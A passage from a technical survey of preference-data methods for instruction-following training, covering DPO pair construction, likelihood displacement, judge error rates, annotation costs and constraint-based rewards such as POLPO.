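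Conflicts could still be harmful. Responses from one model tend to fail the same difficult constraints, so the true share of conflicts is probably well below half. Perfect responses also come from prompts that the model can already complete, and it may learn less from those. Kim and colleagues matched the number of prompts, but not the prompts themselves. Their constraints are also rarely in consistent tension, as content and a word limit are in the hotel letter. Still, the result suggests that occasional conflicts do little damage when the counts come from reliable code.

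Mixing pairs with different count differences had no consistent effect. Adding closer pairs to the 4-to-1 set raised IFEval from 78.49 to 79.97 with four-constraint training prompts but lowered it from 78.88 to 78.47 with five-constraint prompts.

Harder training prompts didn't help either. With rejection sampling and a count difference of three, training on prompts with four, five and six constraints gave 79.70, 79.51 and 77.83 on IFEval. Even on the six-constraint test prompts, the model trained on four constraints outscored the one trained on six, 14.27 to 12.28. With tree search and the same count difference, the two models scored about the same on those test prompts (14.40 and 14.45). Repair and reversal shift the training data toward harder prompts, because both can produce pairs from prompts on which sampling finds no perfect response. Given these results, that shift is unlikely to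 explain their gains.

### Shared openings

To test the effect of shared openings, Kim and colleagues compared tree search with rejection sampling, using the same number of pairs and prompts for each. Across 24 comparisons, shared openings raised accuracy by an average of 0.5 points on IFEval and 1.6 points on the four-constraint test prompts. The researchers consider these gains too small to justify using tree search in ordinary settings.

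The average hides a pattern, which appears when the comparisons for four- and five-constraint training prompts are sorted by count difference:

| Difference in constraints met | Mean gain on IFEval | Mean gain on four-constraint test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +3.2 |
| 2 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +0.9 |

Each row averages only four comparisons, but the pattern makes sense. Removing irrelevant text makes the difference between the responses easier to learn when the chosen one meets only one more constraint than the rejected one. When it meets three more, the pair contains enough useful contrast that some irrelevant text does little harm.

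### Better chosen responses

A different property comes out on top in the work of Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, who argue that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the result. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ be the distributions from which a dataset's chosen and rejected responses come. If the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

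$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Two sets of rejected responses can therefore produce similar models if they differ only in the kinds of responses that are rare among the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected ones worse soon stops helping.

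They add a result for online training, in which the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current policy. The expected gradient for such samples is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

When $\beta$ is small, the multiplier in the DPO gradient stays close to one half for every pair. The gradient term for the rejected responses then averages out, leaving something close to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. In tests, the two methods produced similar models, with IFEval scores of 74.5 and 74.1 after training on UltraFeedback prompts.

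For the main experiments, Pan and colleagues used a reward model to grade responses from several sources, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs with controlled grades. In one set of runs they kept the chosen responses identical and swapped only the rejected ones, which isolates the effect of the gap in quality:

| Change in the pairs | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
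| better chosen responses, large gap throughout | +8.7 | +3.1 |
| better chosen responses, small gap throughout | +7.1 | +1.9 |
| larger gap, identical chosen responses (higher quality) | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| larger gap, identical chosen responses (lower quality) | +0.8 | +0.9 |

Improving the chosen response has a much clearer benefit in general conversation than on IFEval. In another experiment on UltraFeedback prompts, raising the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 0.9 on IFEval. Lowering the rejected response from high to worst quality added 2.9 points on AlpacaEval and 1.4 on IFEval.

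These results seem to contradict those of Kim and colleagues, whose IFEval score fell 5 points just from using better rejected responses. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "gap". Kim and colleagues counted constraints, which are what IFEval tests, while Pan and colleagues used a general reward score that may barely change when a summary is missing.

It also matters which model wrote the responses. Pan and colleagues took many chosen responses from other models, so their model could learn something new by imitating them. Kim and colleagues used chosen responses that the model had written itself. Fine-tuning on those responses alone raised accuracy on the four-constraint test prompts only from 27.77 to 28.17, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 36.68. The rejected responses were also selected because they broke constraints, unlike ordinary samples, so their gradients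 did not average out to zero.

Applying the formula from Pan and colleagues to one constraint supports this reading. Suppose 90% of chosen letters and 80% of rejected letters contain the telephone number, and nothing else about the letters depends on it. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of including the number by $(0.9/0.1)/(0.8/0.2) = 2.25$. If 90% of the rejected letters also contain it, the factor is 1, so training doesn't change the odds of including the number, however good the chosen letters are.

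The quality of the chosen responses is the main alternative explanation for the gains when a stronger model wrote or edited those responses, as in BMC, CLAIR and CRPL. Quality explains less of the gain from methods that use text sampled from the model being trained, such as RPO and MuSC. For these methods, the more likely alternative is a larger difference between the chosen and rejected responses in how many constraints they meet.

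### Small differences and large gaps

Supporters of repaired responses want the two texts to differ as little as possible, while the RPO results favor a wide gap. These recommendations are compatible because a pair should differ little in text that no constraint covers but can still differ on several constraints.

Huang and Goyal tested whether it is enough for the two responses in a pair to be similar. They score each pair by dividing the gap in reward by the distance between the texts. When they selected pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat by this ratio, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 22.4%. When they ignored the reward gap and chose the closest texts, it was 14.8%, compared with 12.6% before this training. Selecting for closeness alone had removed useful differences along with useless ones. Selecting by the reward gap alone also gave 22.4%, so closeness added little for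 this model. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, adding closeness to the reward gap raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%.

They also paired responses from Gemma-2-9B with responses from the weaker Mistral-7B. When a reward model chose the winner in each pair, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct improved from 14.2% to 20.0%. When Gemma's response always won, training on the same texts lowered its score to 10.3%. Gemma's style then marked every chosen response, as capitals did in SPaR's synthetic task. Gemma's responses contained more emojis, for example, and the trained model's answers reflected such differences. The texts in each pair were the same distance apart in both conditions, so distance alone is a poor guide to how much irrelevant differences will hurt training.

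If a pair has $g$ relevant differences that all push the same way and $n$ irrelevant ones that push in random directions, the useful signal grows roughly with $g$ and the noise with $\sqrt{n}$. Going from one relevant difference to three then triples the signal-to-noise ratio, while halving the irrelevant differences raises it by only about 40%. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues, in which a larger count difference added about 5 points on IFEval and a shared opening added at most 1.5 on average. Pairing a letter with a repaired version that meets three more constraints gives both more relevant differences and fewer irrelevant ones, so comparing such pairs with ordinary pairs can't separate the two effects.

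### When near-identical pairs backfire

Using similar responses in a pair also carries a risk, because DPO can reduce its loss while both responses become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement".

Even a pair that differs in one token can produce this effect. Suppose the correct next word is "No" (probability 0.8), the rejected response has "Never" (0.1), and the only other option is "Yes" (0.1). A language model computes an internal state from the preceding text and compares it with a stored vector for each token. In this example, the state is a single number $h$, and each vector is a single number $u$, which is 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Each token's score is $u$ times $h$ plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

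The normalising term of the softmax is the same for both words, so it cancels from the DPO margin:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\big[\log \pi(\text{No}) - \log \pi(\text{Never})\big] = u_{\text{No}} - u_{\text{Never}} = -1$$

Training therefore lowers $h$. If $h$ drops by 1, the score of "No" falls by 1, that of "Never" falls by 2, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. The new probabilities are 0.51, 0.02 and 0.47. "No" is now 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, so the loss has improved. But most of the lost probability has gone to the opposite answer. In general, the log-probability of the chosen token $a$ changes in proportion to

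$$(u_a - \bar u)\cdot(u_a - u_b), \qquad \bar u = \sum_v \pi(v)\,u_v$$

where $b$ is the rejected token. It falls when this product is negative. A real model also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the chosen token directly, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Displacement also occurred in real models. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. Displacement can be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" took its place.

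A further problem in longer responses is that training can lower the probability of the text after the edit, even though both responses share it. Let a word in this shared ending have probability $p$ after the chosen passage and $q$ after the rejected one. The two contexts are nearly identical, so suppose the word's score moves by the same amount in both. The chosen response pushes the score up in proportion to $1-p$, and the rejected one pushes it down in proportion to $1-q$, so the net push is $q-p$. If the word is more likely after the corrected passage, $p$ is larger than $q$ and the word loses probability in both responses. Over an ending of a hundred words, these small losses add up. A shared opening has no such effect because its gradients cancel exactly. By this reasoning, adding a telephone number at the end of a letter is safer than correcting the guest's name at the start, because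 less shared text follows the edit.

### DPO-Positive and later remedies

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024 to keep the chosen response from falling. As given in the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, whose developers used it to train a Polish language model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda \max\left(0,\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

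The last term is a penalty that is zero while the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model, and otherwise grows with the drop in its log-probability. When the penalty applies, the Bielik team's settings of $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 2.5$ give the log-probability of the chosen response a weight of 2.55, compared with 0.05 for the rejected one, so training mostly pushes the chosen response's probability back up. In the example above, ordinary DPO would keep lowering $h$ until "No" had almost disappeared. With those settings, DPO-Positive would keep the probability of "No" close to 0.8, because even a small drop would increase the penalty by more than it would increase the margin over "Never". With only $h$ to adjust, however, the model would then learn almost nothing from the pair.

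Razin and colleagues prefer to remove the pairs responsible. They score each pair by how similar the two responses look to the model. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product, and a higher score means greater similarity. They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they trained to refuse harmful requests. Displacement lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Filtering out the pairs with high scores prevented this, and did so better than adding a term that imitates the chosen response, which is the kind of term that SPaR and IF-CRITIC use.

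Such a filter would suit repaired letters poorly, since it might discard the pairs that a refiner had made most similar. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also object to filtering, because close pairs may still contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It combines the results into an update, so the model can learn from close pairs without minimising the DPO loss on them.

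Other recent work suggests displacement is persistent. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds it on held-out test data as well as in training. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch of DPO kept losing it in the next three. Under SquaredPO, a loss that holds a response more firmly to the reference model as the response's probability falls, 4.21% did.

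None of this shows that displacement harms constraint following in particular. When a repaired letter becomes less likely, the probability it loses may go to other letters that include the telephone number, which would be harmless, or to letters that omit it. But displacement could hide a benefit of closeness in a comparison of close and distant pairs.

### An experiment that would isolate granularity

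Constraint-level pairs are supposed to help because the label is right for every constraint and because the two texts have fewer irrelevant differences. Each claim needs to be tested in its own comparison. Both comparisons can keep the chosen responses the same and change only the rejected ones, as Pan and colleagues did in some runs.

To test irrelevant differences, start with a response F that breaks some constraints. The model repairs it until code confirms that the repaired version, R, is perfect. Then take another response G to the same prompt that breaks exactly the same constraints as F. With 64 samples per prompt, G should often be available. One model trains on R over F and the other on R over G:

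| | Close pairs | Distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | same | same |
| Chosen response | R | R |
| Rejected response | F, from which R was made | G, an independent sample |
| Constraints on which they differ | same | same |
| Judge and number of pairs | same | same |

The models train on the same chosen text, so its quality can't explain a difference between them. The constraint gap and label errors can't explain it either. The shared-opening comparison by Kim and colleagues resembles this design, but its chosen responses weren't the same. It also matched only the counts, so the responses could still differ on different constraints.

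A test of the labels needs an imperfect chosen response, such as one that breaks only the word limit. The rejected response would fail the same two other constraints in both conditions, but break the word limit in only one. Counting failed constraints gives the same label in both conditions, but the pair trains the model to break the word limit only when the rejected response keeps to it. Using a constraint that often conflicts with the others would show whether systematic errors do more harm than the occasional ones in Kim and colleagues' data. For methods that rewrite instructions, the corresponding test would keep both responses and change only the instruction and label, as described for RPO.

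Both comparisons should be run with ordinary DPO and again with DPO-Positive, tracking the probability of the chosen responses each time. If close pairs help only with DPO-Positive, displacement was offsetting their benefit under ordinary DPO. The text in R should also come from the model itself, since most of the gain in the IF-CRITIC ablation disappeared when a stronger model wrote the replacements.

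The test would have to be large. With 541 IFEval prompts, one response each and an accuracy near 78%, the standard error is about 1.8 points for one model and up to 2.5 for the difference between two. Kim and colleagues' average gain from shared openings was half a point on IFEval, and an effect that small would be undetectable in a single pair of runs. More test prompts would reduce the standard error, and training with several random seeds would show how much the models vary from run to run.

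## What finer labels cost and how often they are wrong

The experiment outlined above needs up to 64 samples per prompt, repeated repairs and a judge that makes no mistakes. Kim and colleagues could work on that scale because code checked all their constraints. For soft constraints, a model has to do the checking, which takes more compute and produces more errors.

### Counting the calls

Take the hotel manager's instruction with its six constraints, and suppose a developer samples five letters. Splitting the instruction into a checklist takes one model call, and all five letters share the result. Writing the letters takes five calls. If the judge rules on each constraint in a separate call, judging takes 5 × 6 = 30. If it works through the whole checklist in one pass per letter, judging takes five. For $n$ responses the total cost per instruction is

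$$C = c_{\text{split}} + n\,c_{\text{write}} + J\,c_{\text{judge}} + R\,c_{\text{rewrite}}$$

where $J$ is $nm$ for separate rulings on $m$ constraints and $n$ for whole checklists, and $R$ is the number of repairs or rewritten instructions. A repaired letter also adds to $J$, because the judge has to check it again. Repeated judging multiplies $J$. In the checklist experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues, the judge scored every item 25 times, so a six-item checklist and two responses took 300 scores.

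Using a single pass per letter reduces the number of calls by a larger factor than the number of tokens, because the judge still has to explain each verdict. Suppose the instruction and a letter together have 500 tokens, and the judge writes 80 tokens to explain each verdict. The judge reads 15,000 tokens in thirty separate calls and 2,500 in five passes, but it writes 2,400 tokens either way.

A developer can also put several responses into one call. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced the preference dataset of that name, GPT-4 rated four responses together on several aspects of quality. The researchers found these ratings more precise than a single overall score. But GPT-4 had given the overall scores to one response at a time, and the researchers suggest that rating all four together may have helped it apply a consistent standard. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit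 of rating each aspect separately.

Splitting an instruction into constraints takes little work, and models do it well. Wen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write the checklists for IF-CRITIC. When they inspected its output for 1,000 instructions, 99.3% of the constraints and 97.5% of the complete checklists were correct. The errors are few, but each one affects every response to that instruction. If the checklist omits the ban on exclamation marks, for example, none of the letters will be checked for them. Developers who write the constraints themselves, as in the RPO experiments, already have the list.

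### How rare perfect responses are

If a model satisfies each constraint independently with probability 0.8, a letter with six constraints is perfect $0.8^6$ = 26% of the time, and one with ten constraints 11% of the time. Getting one perfect letter therefore takes about four samples on average for six constraints and nine for ten. If the judge stops at the first failure, a six-constraint letter needs an average of 3.7 verdicts instead of six. This works only for methods that just need a perfect response, because RPO and any method that counts satisfied constraints need a verdict on every constraint.

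Huang and colleagues compared RPO's reversal with two other ways of building pairs from five sampled responses. One uses the samples directly, and the other has GPT-4o-mini refine the best one first. The table shows the share of cases in which each approach produced the required kind of pair.

| Pairs built by | Different scores | Dominated | Perfect chosen response, under five constraints | Perfect chosen response, five or more |
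|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct sampling | 77% | 63% | 59% | 23% |
| refining the best response | 100% | 88% | 81% | 28% |
| reversing constraints | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 23% describes the best of five attempts, so it is worse than it looks beside the 26% calculated above for a single attempt. If each constraint were met 80% of the time and failures were independent, at least one of five letters would meet every constraint 78% of the time with six constraints and 43% with ten. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used, satisfies about 72% of constraints on SysBench, which would lower the six-constraint figure to 52%. The 23% may be lower still because the training queries were harder than SysBench, or because the five responses kept failing the same constraints.

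Refinement raised the share of chosen responses that were perfect from 59% to 81% for short constraint lists, but only from 23% to 28% for lists of five or more, where sampling had failed most often. SPaR's tree search would probably do better, but each correction requires writing and judging another response.

Reversal reaches 100% by construction, assuming every verdict and rewritten constraint is right. In a manual audit of 500 reversals, Huang and colleagues rated 85.2% as perfect, 4.0% as slightly wrong but acceptable, and 8.4% as unacceptable, and 2.4% of the constraints had no opposite. If the last two kinds of failure occur independently across constraints, 20% of instructions with two reversed constraints contain at least one unusable reversal, as do 29% of those with three.

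Bad reversals can spoil a pair in different ways. In one case, the model reversed "use at least one metaphor" into "use a maximum of one metaphor". A chosen response without metaphors satisfies the new constraint, but so does a rejected response with exactly one, so the two no longer differ in whether they satisfy it. Other reversals set a new demand that the chosen response may also break, as when a requirement to end with an exclamation mark became one to end with a period.

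Reversal produces more pairs from the same verdicts. The 30 verdicts on five letters can supply up to 20 RPO pairs, whereas pairing the best letter with the worst yields only one. The extra pairs may not help much, since neither DPO nor RPO clearly improved in these experiments when the training set grew from 5,000 pairs to 20,000.

### The time a judge takes

To build DPO data with IF-CRITIC, Wen and colleagues had to score 185,000 responses from each model. With six constraints per instruction, judging each constraint in a separate call would have required 1.1 million calls per model. QwQ-32B took 13.4 times as long as IF-CRITIC to score Qwen's responses and 12.8 times as long to score Llama's. The difference was smaller in GRPO, where a step with QwQ-32B took about three times as long as one with IF-CRITIC, because each step also includes generating text and updating the model.

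This gap arises partly because QwQ-32B has more than twice as many parameters as IF-CRITIC and reasons at length before it answers. It may also have judged the constraints one at a time. The Skywork reward model took 0.79 times as long as IF-CRITIC, so verdicts on every constraint took only about a quarter more time than a single score. However, Skywork is a smaller model and ran on different software.

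Wen and colleagues spent about $4,000 on API calls, or less than one cent per critique, to create training data for IF-CRITIC, a specialised judge. The data covered 110,000 responses. The two models that checked the critiques rejected 11.3% of them. Without any filtering, the finished judge's mean F1 score over four test sets fell from 0.865 to 0.790. Removing only the step in which Python scripts measured lengths lowered the score to 0.816.

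### Missed violations and false alarms

Most judges recognise satisfied constraints well. Every model that Wen and colleagues tried had an F1 score of at least 0.849 for satisfied constraints on all four test sets. The scores for violated constraints were lower and varied much more. The table gives the mean F1 for violated constraints, first with each constraint judged separately and then with the whole checklist in one prompt. The other columns give percentages for EvalCritic, a set with 1,005 satisfied and 406 violated constraints, calculated from the published F1 scores and the size of the set.

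| Judge | F1 on violations: separate | F1 on violations: checklist | Violations found: separate | Violations found: checklist | False alarms: separate | False alarms: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.785 | 0.774 | 79% | 71% | 14% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 0.740 | 0.763 | 71% | 69% | 11% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.696 | 0.712 | 72% | 67% | 16% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.687 | 0.686 | 72% | 56% | 17% | 5% |
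| GPT-4.1 | 0.674 | 0.628 | 49% | 41% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.570 | 0.524 | 34% | 25% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.446 | 0.395 | 23% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| IF-CRITIC (14B) | – | 0.794 | – | 77% | – | 5% |

Qwen2.5-72B missed more than three quarters of the violations. The same model scored responses in the checklist experiment, although there it gave repeated, graded scores and had help from programs.

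Wen and colleagues report that reasoning models typically judge better when given the whole checklist, while other models do better with one constraint at a time. They suggest that judging many constraints at once is harder, but that long reasoning lets a model consider how the constraints relate. o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B all had higher F1, averaged over satisfied and violated constraints, with the whole checklist. Gemini-3-Pro did about equally well either way.

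Models seem to judge more leniently when they see the whole checklist. On EvalCritic, all eight general models that Wen and colleagues tested, including one not in the table, found fewer violations this way, and nearly all of them also raised fewer false alarms. The leniency helped reasoning models overall because they had been raising many false alarms. The other models had raised few to begin with, so they mostly just missed more violations. A single pass takes less compute, but it makes an already lenient judge such as Llama-3.3-70B more lenient.

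Training can remove this disadvantage. When Wen and colleagues trained a version of IF-CRITIC to judge constraints separately, it scored 0.017 to 0.036 lower on every test set than the version that judges the whole checklist.

The same general models do worse on harder instructions. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions, including multi-turn conversations and system messages, with human judgments of every constraint in 6,011 responses. On violated constraints, a human judge had an F1 score of 0.744, compared with 0.681 for Gemini-3-Pro, 0.455 for QwQ-32B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5-72B. About a quarter of the constraints were violated, so a judge that called every constraint violated would have scored about 0.41. Judges also did worse when instructions had more constraints or combined them in more complex ways, and when the responses were better. Reliable labels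 will therefore be harder to get as the model being trained improves.

On the same benchmark, scoring constraints one by one still ranked responses more accurately than comparing two whole responses, despite the missed violations.

In *MCJudgeBench*, judges with good overall accuracy can still be unreliable on the rarer "partial" and "no" cases. The benchmark's responses satisfy 555 of its 653 constraints, partly satisfy 33 and violate 65, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85% of the time. *MCJudgeBench* also put the same question to each judge five times and counted how often its answers differed. Letting a judge reason first made it more accurate but not always more consistent, which gives developers a reason to collect repeated verdicts.

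### From a wrong verdict to a wrong pair

Small error rates add up when a response has to pass every check. Let $p$ be the chance that a response satisfies a constraint, $f$ the judge's rate of false alarms and $u$ the share of violations it overlooks. If all errors are independent, the share of truly perfect responses among those judged perfect is

$$\left(\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f)+(1-p)u}\right)^{m}$$

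This share is 70% with $p = 0.8$, six constraints and IF-CRITIC's error rates from EvalCritic. It falls to 32% when Qwen2.5-72B judges the whole checklist, barely above the 26% expected from choosing letters at random. A lenient judge labels many responses "perfect", so a high yield isn't evidence that the labels are good.

Methods that only need to know which letter is better can tolerate more errors when the letters' totals are far apart. Suppose both letters contain an exclamation mark and the second also lacks the telephone number, so the correct totals are 5 and 4. If the judge doesn't notice that the telephone number is missing, the letters tie and the pair is lost. If it also fails to see the telephone number in the first letter, the totals become 4 and 5, which reverses the label. A judge that compares the letters directly on that constraint can reverse the label with a single mistake.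 When the correct totals are 5 and 1, one wrong verdict still leaves the first letter ahead by three.

If each of the twelve verdicts has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, close to IF-CRITIC's overall error rate on EvalCritic, the results are:

| True totals | Correct label | Tie | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| 5 and 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

RPO's wider gaps give similar protection, but RPO is open to a different kind of error. If the judge wrongly decides that the chosen letter lacks the telephone number, the new instruction forbids the number, and the chosen letter violates that constraint. The letter may still be better on the other constraints, but the pair trains the model to ignore this one.

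Even correct verdicts don't always give a sound preference. For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues built dominated pairs from the human verdicts and had two annotators check each one. Only 71.2% were kept. Annotators removed a pair if, for example, both responses broke a constraint but the supposedly worse one broke it less severely. Letters of 155 and 300 words both fail a 150-word limit, so they get the same yes-or-no verdict. Annotators also removed pairs in which the responses differed greatly in style or writing quality.

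### Replacing the judge with code

Where code can check a constraint, it avoids many of these errors. For CRPL, Li and colleagues test each constraint's program on six cases written by a model. The program must run and get more than 80% of the cases right (at least five), or the model rewrites it. An accepted program can check any number of responses without another model call.

They compared these programs with a single program for the whole instruction and with a model that judged the whole response. The responses were to 108 IFEval prompts, for which the official checker supplied the correct verdicts. They then used each method to build DPO data and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it.

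| Check | Correct responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Flawed responses accepted | Flawed responses rejected | Instruction accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one program per constraint | 66 | 15 | 0 | 27 | 85.4% |
| one program per instruction | 47 | 34 | 0 | 27 | 84.0% |
| model judge | 52 | 29 | 4 | 23 | 80.8% |

Neither kind of program accepted a flawed response, while the model judge accepted four. Wrong rejections were more common, and they could also harm training, since a response that fails the check may become the rejected half of a pair. Of the 52 responses that the model judge rejected, 29 were perfect. The share was nearly the same for single programs (34 of 61) and lower for separate ones (15 of 42).

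The training results suggest that accepting flawed responses does more harm than rejecting good ones, though the evidence is weak because it comes from one small test set. The single programs wrongly rejected the most responses, yet the model trained on their labels scored only 1.4 points below the best, a difference of one or two prompts. The model trained on the model judge's labels scored 4.6 points below the best, a difference of about five prompts. The model judge also gave one verdict per response, so the experiment doesn't show how a model that judged each constraint separately would have compared. CRPL reached 90.7% in its main results, so these runs probably used less data or a different mixture.

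Such programs cannot check much of what people ask for. Wen and colleagues report that code alone could not reliably check most of the hard constraints in their training instructions. For example, to check a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each, a program would have to find the titles before it could count the words. For length constraints, they had a model extract the relevant passage and a script measure it. *LIFT* (2026) similarly gives model judges only the text that a constraint governs instead of the whole response.

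### What people need for the same work

The best figures on human effort come from Fine-Grained RLHF. Wu and colleagues gave the same workers two tasks, and both took about six minutes per question. In one, a worker marked every error in a single answer by type and position, then rewrote the answer to correct them. In the other, a worker compared four answers in all six possible pairs. Detailed feedback therefore took about four times as long per answer, six minutes rather than a minute and a half.

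However, the detailed task also produces corrected answers, each of which could serve as the chosen response in a repaired pair, with the original as the rejected one. The underlying dataset's developers took about 15 minutes to write an answer from scratch.

Workers agreed more on each type of error than on which answer was better, which Wu and colleagues attribute to more concrete definitions. The workers often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, so the researchers recorded errors by sentence or part of a sentence. Annotators also disagree about constraints. In IF-RewardBench, the Cohen's kappa for their initial verdicts was 0.67 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), rising to 0.87 at the later cross-checking stage.

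Wu and colleagues paid $1.65 per question for human feedback in Fine-Grained RLHF. At that rate, feedback on the 110,000 responses used for IF-CRITIC would have cost about $180,000, compared with $4,000 for the API calls. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the answers in Fine-Grained RLHF were short, but it helps explain why most methods for building pairs rely on models and use human annotators mainly for audits and test sets.

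The table lists what each method needs to build its training pairs, beyond the instructions themselves.

| Method | Responses | Judging | Repair or rewriting | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist scores (RLCF) | two per instruction | 25 scores per item and response, plus programs | none | 72B model for checklists and scores |
| Best and worst of ten (IF-CRITIC) | ten per instruction | one checklist pass per response | none | trained 14B judge and checklist writer |
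| SPaR | several per prompt, in three rounds | repeated verdicts on responses, and a check of every correction | tree search over corrections | GPT-4o-Mini to prepare the smaller models |
| BMC | an existing preference pair | none after the original label | one edit of the losing response | GPT-4 |
| RPO | five per turn | a verdict on every constraint | reversal of each failed constraint | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
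| MuSC | two per instruction | none | removal of about 30% of the constraints | none |
| IOPO | one new response per edited instruction | a score for the new response and a final plausibility check | edited constraints | 72B model for all steps |
| CRPL | enough to cover each region | one program per hard constraint | one rewrite per constraint and relationship | DeepSeek-V3.1 |

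## Using constraint scores as rewards instead of building pairs

A developer who has a verdict on every constraint can skip building pairs and use the verdicts directly in reinforcement learning, rewarding each response for the constraints it meets. When programs do the checking, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is the main alternative to finer preference pairs. In the IF-CRITIC experiment, GRPO raised Qwen's SysBench score by 22 points more than DPO did with the same judge.

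### What an averaged reward hides

GRPO reinforces the responses that score above their group's average and discourages the rest. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$, its tokens all get the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The reward can be 1 for a response that meets every constraint and 0 for any other, but then the model learns nothing from a group in which no response meets them all. Rewarding the share of constraints met avoids this problem. However, that share is a total, so it has the same weakness as choosing the winner of a pair by counting the constraints met.

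Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, use a small programming task to show how much damage this can do. A program must return "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the number itself. The program has three branches, and the first that matches decides the output. They test it on the numbers 1 to 60, so it has 60 constraints to meet.

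Only 33 is a multiple of both. A program that checks for 3 and then for 11 gets every number right except 33 and scores 59. A correct program has to check for 33 first. Suppose another program checks for 33 and then for 3, but has no working branch for 11. It fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55 and scores 56. An averaged reward gives a higher score to the first program, although only the second has the necessary check for 33.

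The policy in this task is a small table of probabilities, not a language model. After training on the averaged reward for 153,600 sampled programs, it passed 98% of the tests on average but had a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly. Only one of five runs reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program within 512,000 samples. With the method Yamashita and colleagues propose, all five runs reached that level after about 100,000 samples. They designed the task to expose the problem, so the results don't show how often it occurs.

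### Four letters and three constraints

Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO) ranks responses by dominance. One response ranks above another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. If each meets a constraint that the other breaks, the method leaves them unranked.

The table covers four letters to the hotel guest and three constraints. The last two columns show how strongly each method raises or lowers a letter's probability at the start of training. These two columns use different scales, so only the pattern within each one is meaningful.

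| Letter | Under 150 words | No exclamation marks | Ends with telephone number | Averaged reward | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | satisfies | satisfies | fails | +1.41 | +0.64 |
| 2 | satisfies | fails | fails | 0 | +0.08 |
| 3 | fails | fails | satisfies | 0 | +0.36 |
| 4 | fails | fails | fails | −1.41 | −1.08 |

An all-or-nothing reward would give no training signal for this group, because no letter meets every constraint. The averaged reward gives Letters 2 and 3 a weight of zero, so it does not reinforce Letter 3, the only letter with the telephone number. Under dominance, Letter 1 beats Letters 2 and 4, and Letters 2 and 3 each beat Letter 4. No letter beats Letter 3, so POLPO reinforces it.

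To turn these relations into a loss, Yamashita and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. It fills a ranking from the top, and picks each response from those that remain with a probability proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is DPO's implicit reward. If $s_k$ is the score of the response in place $k$, a ranking of $N$ responses has the probability

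$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j \ge k} e^{s_j}}$$

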